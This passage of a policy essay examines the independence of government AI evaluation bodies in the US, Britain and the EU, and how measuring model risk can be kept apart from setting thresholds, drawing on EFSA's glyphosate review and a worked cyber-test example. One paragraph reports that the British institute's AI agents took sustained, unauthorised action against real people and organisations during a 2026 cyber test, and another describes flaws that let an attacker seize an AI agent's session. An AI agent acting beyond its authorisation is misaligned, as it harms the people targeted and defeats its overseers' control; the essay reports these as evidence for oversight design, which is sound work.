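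But influence that depends on a few officials can end when they leave. The three staff members were supposed to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and within six weeks one of those two had reportedly been fired. Under the new arrangement, the centre would also answer to an official who had reportedly told it to stop publishing. Outsiders would benefit less from the centre's greater access to the president if they could no longer read what it had told him.

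### The British institute and the EU AI Office

The British institute is also part of DSIT, a government department that tries to attract AI companies to Britain and to get more businesses and public services to use their products. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. The department was therefore hoping to benefit from a company whose models its own institute tests.

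The institute's remit narrowed to security risks when it was renamed, leaving out algorithmic bias and freedom of speech, according to Raconteur, a British business magazine. The change was less complete than this suggests, since DSIT's later contract with Prolific still covered many studies of how AI affects people. Even so, ministers had shown that they could drop a subject without changing any results. For example, if the institute never tests a recruitment model for racial bias, it won't produce awkward findings that someone might want to suppress.

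During a routine cyber test in 2026, the AI Security Institute's AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute published a report on the incident. Its willingness to publish something embarrassing about itself is better evidence of candour than a critical report on a foreign company. Publishing a finding that undermined a minister's deal with a developer would be a harder test, and the institute has little legal protection if it ever has to do so.

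In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law to make the institute an arm's-length body. Two years later, the institute still has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its name, remit or leadership by administrative decision.

The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act gives the Commission the power to test models. European treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which makes it harder for a French minister to protect a French developer. But the Office is part of the Commission department that also funds AI research and encourages companies to adopt the technology. The Commission created the Office by its own decision in January 2024 and can reorganise it.

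The powers also belong to the Commission as a whole, so the people who decide on a fine have wider concerns than safety. Most of the leading developers are American, and a severe finding against one could complicate trade talks with Washington. A lenient finding about a European company could look like favouritism. The Act's scientific panel provides some protection, because officials would find its warnings hard to ignore.

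### Pressure on the people under contract

Outside suppliers can't fully escape these pressures. SecureBio holds an order from the American centre and also works with Anthropic. If Burns lost his job because he had worked at Anthropic, a supplier with ties to the company might worry about losing its next order. The centre's standing agreements don't guarantee any orders, so officials could drop a supplier without giving a reason. There is no sign that they have done this to SecureBio, but the possibility alone can make a supplier more cautious.

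The forensic psychologists in the earlier experiment favoured their side without being asked. Similarly, an AI evaluator that reads about a minister's quarrel with a developer can guess which answer the minister would welcome.

Officials can also influence a contractor more directly, by leaving a sensitive question out of the specification or asking for gentler wording when they comment on a draft. The institute could keep every draft and every signed official comment, and publish them with the final report except where security prevents it. Officials would then need a reason to request a change such as "weak" to "improving". Banning comments altogether would make the reports worse, because some comments will correct real mistakes.

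### Protecting a public buyer from its own government

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, a public body whose job includes telling ministers things they would rather not hear, took over the government's official economic forecasts from the Treasury in 2010. A later law requires it to work independently, and a parliamentary committee can veto the appointment of its chair. An AI institute could have a similar board, with members who serve fixed terms and whom ministers can't dismiss for an unwelcome report.

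A government can also get round such protections by not requesting an assessment at all. In September 2022 ministers announced large tax cuts without asking the budget office for a forecast. Parliament responded in 2024 with a law that requires the office to assess major tax and spending measures even if the Treasury hasn't asked. An AI institute would likewise need the right to begin a test without a minister's permission.

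The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the American centre's existing work into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports evaluators, argues that legislation would help protect the centre from politics. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but requiring it to test models doesn't necessarily require it to publish the results.

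Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. Transformer mentions the Departments of Energy, State and War (the administration's name for the Pentagon). Each would bring its own interests. The Pentagon wants to use the models and has fought with Anthropic over the terms, while the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A separate agency would avoid the most obvious of these conflicts, but a body with a few dozen staff would have to run its own security, legal and contracts offices.

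A duty to publish would probably do more good for less money. The wording should be stricter than "as appropriate", which would always let officials decide against publishing. The law could require an institute to announce within 90 days which model it had tested, for which risks, and what it had concluded overall. Officials could classify the details, but they would have to say publicly that they had done so and show the full report to a cross-party committee of legislators. Even publishing just the number of withheld reports would help, because readers could then tell whether two alarming published reports were all the institute had produced or two out of eight.

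A government can also put pressure on an institute through its budget, so an institute is safer if its budget is fixed for several years. The American centre instead has a yearly budget and, according to Transformer, a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. An institute that needs a new funding decision from ministers or Congress every year has a reason to avoid offending them just before they decide. But with a longer budget, an institute that does poor work would also keep its money, and legislators can still cut the funding in a crisis.

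Having another buyer in a different country is harder to undo than any of these protections. When the American government stopped publishing assessments, the British institute was free to continue. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Consumer groups and donors also buy evaluations of released products. But a foreign institute needs the developer's consent to evaluate an unreleased American model, and an American government in dispute with the developer could discourage it from cooperating.

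Several countries could also buy a test together. The July report on Kimi K3 appeared on both the British and American institutes' websites, a month after the American centre was reportedly told to stop publishing. British involvement may have helped get it published, though Washington could easily approve a report that placed a Chinese model behind American ones. Institutes from several countries already meet to agree on testing methods, most recently in Seoul, and could negotiate a shared contract there.

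The important clause in a joint purchase contract would let each government publish the findings without the others' permission. If the partners had to agree on every sentence, the most cautious government would decide what went into the report. A separate right to publish would make it pointless for one government to hide a finding that its partners could release the same day. The partners might still withhold findings to avoid offending an ally, and they would share fewer secrets with a government they expected to publish them. Joint purchase therefore suits tests of safeguards or persuasion better than tests that use classified weapons research.

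## Whether measuring can be kept apart from deciding

Even an institute that its government leaves alone could make policy through its tests. Leicht wanted evaluators to provide a technical service while other people argued about what the law should require. This works only if evaluators can measure what a model does without deciding how much danger is acceptable. Regulators of food and chemicals have argued about a similar division since the 1980s.

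### From a risk to a decision

Six steps separate a concern about a model from action on it. The table shows who would take each step when an institute buys an evaluation.

| Step | What it involves | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Deciding which harm to look for | Ministers or legislators set the remit, and institute staff choose within it |
| Designing the test | Writing tasks and marking rules, and picking comparisons | The supplier, to the institute's specification |
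| Running the test | Setting up the model, drawing out its abilities and recording its score | The supplier or institute staff |
| Interpreting the result | Judging what the score means outside the test | Institute staff |
| Setting the threshold | Deciding which result should lead to action | Legislators, a regulator or the developer |
| Deciding what follows | Releasing, delaying or restricting the model | Usually the developer, though the European Commission can intervene |

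A supplier that only writes and runs tests plays little part in the final decision. The European contractors play a larger part because they also suggest thresholds. An institute may be involved in almost every step. In its first year, the AI Security Institute began to identify abilities that should trigger action to reduce a risk, and it hoped to define in advance which test results would cross each threshold. The institute can't stop a release, but if a law or a developer's policy adopted its thresholds, its staff would have settled much of the decision before anyone else saw a result.

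### What the 1983 report recommended

In the early 1980s, critics questioned American regulators' decisions about saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and many other substances. Congress asked for a study of how to make the underlying science more reliable and objective. One proposal was to move the scientific work from the regulators to a separate organisation.

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) distinguished risk assessment, which estimates the harm a substance may do, from risk management, which weighs that harm against costs and other considerations to decide what to do. It recommended that agencies keep the two clearly distinct in their thinking. It also recommended that, before a significant decision, an agency publish a written assessment that separates its scientific basis from its policy basis. Independent scientists would review the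 assessment, even if the agency planned not to regulate. The agency would not have to follow their criticism, but it would respond publicly.

The committee declined to recommend separate organisations. It surveyed several agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the two groups of staff reduced policy's influence on the science. Separation could also stop assessors from explaining to decision-makers how weak the evidence was. The committee thought the basic problem was missing data, which no reorganisation would supply. The US Environmental Protection Agency endorsed the distinction in 1984, according to EPA (2015).

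Many people remembered the message as stricter than it was. Mirer (2003), who had served on the committee, complained about this 20 years later in *Distortions of the 'Mis-Read' Book*. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) describes one misreading, that assessors should know nothing about the decision their work will inform. Assessors who don't know the options may answer the wrong question or carry on with analysis nobody needs. The 2008 committee wanted officials to set out the options first and have assessors compare them, without letting officials' preferences influence the calculations.

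An institute should therefore tell its supplier what decision the evaluation will inform. Suppose a developer is choosing between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it only to security firms for the first two months. A supplier told only to "test cyber ability" might spend weeks finding the hardest network the model can break into. Comparing how much the model helps novices with how much it helps professionals would be more useful, because the developer is deciding who gets it first.

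The 1983 committee may have underestimated how much organisational structure matters when political pressure is strong. The Environmental Protection Agency has ended IRIS as an independent programme for assessing chemical hazards. Food Manufacturing's *What Happens When the EPA Sidelines Its Independent Chemical Referee* reports that the work will move to offices that also weigh economic effects and policy priorities. Those offices could still write careful assessments and send them out for review, but their managers could stop doing so when an assessment was inconvenient.

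### Value judgements inside the assessment

A more basic objection is that assessors can't avoid value judgements, however well an agency protects them. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. She starts from the two ways a study can go wrong, by reporting a harm that doesn't exist (a false positive) or by missing one that does (a false negative).

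Researchers who give dioxin to laboratory animals have to decide how much more cancer the exposed animals must develop before the difference counts as a real effect. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Researchers can reduce both errors only with a better study, such as one with more animals. For any given study, choosing a standard means deciding whether it is worse to leave people exposed to a poison or to restrict a harmless chemical.

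Other philosophers reply that scientists should report the evidence and let whoever uses it worry about the consequences of error. Douglas answers that scientists make many of these choices too early for anyone else to see, such as whether a piece of data is sound or which method to trust. An official who receives only the conclusion can't undo them. She thinks values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but can't serve as evidence.

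The same thing happens when a grader marks a model's answer about making a toxin. If the answer gets nine steps right and omits the tenth, a grader who is more afraid of missing a danger is more likely to mark it dangerous. A strict rubric moves that choice from the grader to whoever wrote the rubric. The institute could publish the score under two rubrics and let readers choose, which partly answers Douglas, but it can't do that for every small choice in an evaluation because there may be hundreds.

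### How Europe decided on glyphosate

European food law goes further than the 1983 committee by giving the two jobs to different bodies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks, and the European Commission, the European Parliament and national authorities decide what to do about them. Under *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), assessments must be independent, objective and transparent, and the decision-makers must take EFSA's opinions into account, along with "other legitimate factors".

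In food safety, measuring isn't completely separate from deciding. According to EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*, decision-makers choose which food additives EFSA should re-examine first. *Product, not process!* explains that, under international food standards, decision-makers should also set the policy for assessments in advance, after consulting the assessors.

The weedkiller glyphosate shows how this works. In 2019 a group of companies applied to renew its approval and later submitted the required scientific studies. Four countries made a first assessment, which EFSA and experts from across the EU then reviewed. EFSA gave its conclusions to the Commission in July 2023, and that November the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033, with conditions. National authorities still have to authorise each product that contains glyphosate.

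EFSA reported some gaps in the data on glyphosate but no "critical" areas of concern. According to Food Safety, a trade publication, a concern is critical if it affects every proposed use of a substance, and a critical concern prevents approval. If EFSA had found one, its scientific conclusion would have largely decided whether glyphosate was approved. EFSA has said that it developed the categories in its conclusions through continuous discussion with the Commission and the member states. The assessors and decision-makers therefore agreed on what the labels meant before EFSA applied them to glyphosate.

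An AI institute could copy this by agreeing with ministers, before any test, what it will mean by a "critical" result. It could also publish its records as EFSA did. EFSA's *Glyphosate* says the authority published the comments it received, how experts had dealt with them, and an assessment report of about 11,000 pages. When a new study of glyphosate and cancer appeared in 2025, the Commission sent the dispute about the evidence back to the scientists by asking EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency to evaluate the study.

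EFSA doesn't carry out its own experiments, which makes its job easier because it can criticise a study without defending its own work. An institute that buys a test, runs it and interprets the score has to judge evidence it helped to produce. The glyphosate assessment also took almost four years, much longer than any developer will wait.

### One score and two thresholds

Suppose an institute has 100 tasks in which a model must break into a practice network. Forty are easy, 40 are medium and 20 are hard. The model gets one attempt at each and completes 24 easy tasks, six medium ones and no hard ones, so it scores 30%.

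If the threshold is 25%, the developer has to delay the release and improve the safeguards, but if it is 40%, the release goes ahead. Two people could agree about everything the test measured and still prefer different thresholds. One might prefer the lower figure out of worry about hospitals with old computers, while the other might prefer the higher one so that security staff can get the model quickly and find weaknesses in their own systems.

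The evaluator can also affect the outcome without changing the threshold. The table shows five other ways to test the same model. In the first two, the model's success rates stay at 60% on easy tasks, 15% on medium ones and zero on hard ones.

| Change to the test | Score | Threshold of 25% | Threshold of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Delay | Release |
| More hard tasks (20 easy, 40 medium, 40 hard) | 18% | Release | Release |
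| More easy tasks (70 easy, 20 medium, 10 hard) | 45% | Delay | Delay |
| A rushed set-up, with 18 easy and 3 medium tasks completed | 21% | Release | Release |
| A better scaffold, with 30 easy and 12 medium tasks completed | 42% | Delay | Delay |
| Three attempts at each task | 53% | Delay | Delay |

The last row assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a model often fails the same task repeatedly for the same reason, so the rise would probably be smaller. Even so, an evaluator could defend any of these designs except the rushed one, and a supplier with five days might have time only for that one.

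Chance adds more uncertainty. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, a score of 30% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 21% to 39%. The institute then has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold of 25%. Requiring a delay unless the whole range is below 25% would cause more false alarms, while requiring one only if the whole range is above 25% would miss more dangerous models. Choosing between these rules raises Douglas's problem again. With 400 tasks and the same score, the range would narrow to about 25.5% to 34.5%, and both rules would require a delay. The institute can therefore avoid some value judgements by paying for more tasks.

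The AI Security Institute can't keep measuring apart from deciding when it chooses test tasks. It found that models' performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how a model would perform in the others. To decide how many tasks to take from each area, the institute needs a view about which attacks would do the most damage and who is likely to attempt them.

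Writing the plan before testing makes it harder to adjust a test to get a convenient score. The institute prepares its methods and the likely form of its headline claims before it gets the model. But its plans leave out the final prompts and set-up, because staff must adapt these to each model. In the example, set-up alone moved the score from 21% to 42%. A plan could instead fix the effort, such as three engineers for ten days, and require the institute to report how the score changed as they worked. If the score was still rising on the tenth day, readers would know that 30% was too low.

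### Opposite readings and results without consequences

Leicht pointed out that people can interpret a score differently even when nobody disputes it. He called this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. A typical result is that a model did something under certain conditions. People who already worried about the behaviour notice that the model did it, while others notice the conditions. In the example, the first group would say that the model broke into 30 networks, and the second that it had been told to attack and faced no human defenders.

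Leicht thought both groups could oversimplify. A more capable model will usually be better at dangerous things as well as useful ones, so the ability alone may not be alarming. But people also tell models to do bad things in real use, not just in tests. He wanted evaluators to focus more on how often a model misbehaves without encouragement and how much extra harm it would cause in practice. These measurements would leave the two groups less to argue about, though they could still disagree about how much harm to accept.

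Leicht also worried that people would get used to ignoring evaluations. When he wrote in December 2024, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve particular results before release. Developers published worrying findings and released the models anyway, and evaluators rarely recommended otherwise. Leicht argued that evaluators should have objected much more loudly if the findings showed serious danger. But he believed the findings were only early signs of where the technology was heading, in which case the dramatic publicity made later warnings easier to dismiss. He imagined opponents of regulation pointing out that evaluators had worried about OpenAI's o1, which had then caused no substantial damage.

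A run of harmless releases would be weak evidence that evaluators had exaggerated the danger. Suppose they correctly warn that each of ten models has a 10% chance of causing serious damage. If the risks are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of the models does. The harmless releases would show exaggeration only if evaluators had made the danger sound much more likely than in this example, and most findings include no estimate of how likely it is.

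Leicht's remedy was to turn results into graded recommendations, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Whoever wrote them would also state whether a finding was about the current model or about progress towards future ones. Outsiders could then check whether the warnings had been reasonable. He didn't insist that evaluators write the recommendations, and suggested that a neutral body could combine the results instead.

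This recombines some of what Leicht wanted to separate. Nobody can recommend a delay on the basis of a 30% score without deciding how much risk is worth taking. An evaluator that makes the recommendation is therefore giving policy advice. The evaluator can stay out of the argument if the institute makes the recommendation instead, but the institute then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Leicht recognised that someone would have to make judgements that go beyond the observations. His division survives in a weaker form, in which the people who sell tests don't recommend what to do about the results.

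Kalkar and colleagues separate measuring from deciding at an earlier point. They call findings "evidence, not verdicts" and say that private evaluators shouldn't decide which risks warrant government intervention. Legislators and standards bodies should set the rules, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers should decide what the findings mean for them. They also want evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

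The evaluators still judge whether a system meets specified requirements. If the requirement is "scores below 25% on this test", the finding is almost a verdict, and the standards body has made the decision by setting the figure. That doesn't make the figure scientific, but it is probably better than leaving the decision to the evaluator, because the standards body can choose the figure before it knows which company will benefit.

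The British institute could still influence decisions by saying that a model is too dangerous, even though it refuses to certify any model as safe. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it clearly has that ability, but a model that fails might succeed with a better scaffold. An institute could therefore recommend delays without ever recommending a release, and its silence would mean only that it hadn't found a reason to object. Developers would dislike this, and some would probably describe the silence as approval.

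A recommendation can also leave the value judgement to the reader. For the model in the example, the institute could write that anyone unwilling to accept a large increase in attacks on poorly defended networks should delay the release, and that anyone willing to accept it should warn the owners of those networks before the release. This is more useful than just reporting "30%". A minister who ignored the recommendation would also have to admit to accepting the risk.

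### What institutes' results have changed

Institutes' findings have led developers to fix their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its users. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The product was already on sale, so the finding did not affect the decision to release it.

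Developers have also fixed problems that institutes found before release. But these repairs don't show whether a company would have held back a model with a problem it couldn't fix, which is the case that matters most to Leicht's argument.

Leicht worried about measurements that lead to no decision. With Fable 5, the American government seems to have made a decision without relying much on its own centre's measurement. That can damage an institute's credibility too, since developers have less reason to cooperate with careful tests if officials base their decisions on something else.

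For models with open weights, customers may be the ones who act on a finding. Senator Budd, for example, believed the centre's reports had helped businesses, but he gave no figures, and some of those businesses might have avoided the Chinese models anyway.

Institutes could make their influence easier to judge by keeping a public log. For each serious finding, they would record when they told the developer and whether the developer fixed the problem before release, fixed it later or did nothing. If publishing the details would be dangerous, they could give only the type of problem. After a year or two, the log would show whether Leicht was right that people were learning to ignore the results.

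### Which steps can be separated

Once the institute has fixed the tasks, the scoring rules and the amount of effort, running the test is the easiest step to separate from policy. A supplier doesn't need an opinion about AI regulation to run 100 tasks, and a second team can check its work by rerunning 20 of them. The institute's staff also needn't make the final decision about whether a company may release a model, just as EFSA's scientists don't approve pesticides.

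Choosing which risks to test for is a political decision, and legislators or ministers can make it openly without telling the testers what to find. They should leave the institute some freedom to choose risks itself, because a politician may not know about a new danger or may prefer that nobody look for it.

Designing a test and interpreting its result are hard to separate from deciding policy, because both require technical knowledge but also depend on which mistakes the institute considers worse. Giving these steps to a supplier with no stake in policy would hide the value judgements without removing them. The institute should instead publish its reasons for the mix of tasks, the rubric and the number of attempts, and have outside scientists review them before the test. When the details are secret, the reviewers will need security clearance.

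Technical staff can estimate what a score of 25% or 40% would mean for a hospital's network, but they have no special authority to say how many attacks on hospitals are acceptable. A minister or regulator who answers to the public should use those estimates to set the threshold before the test, and publish the reasons. If the model then scores 30% and the minister wants to raise the threshold from 25% to 40%, everyone will be able to see that only the policy changed.
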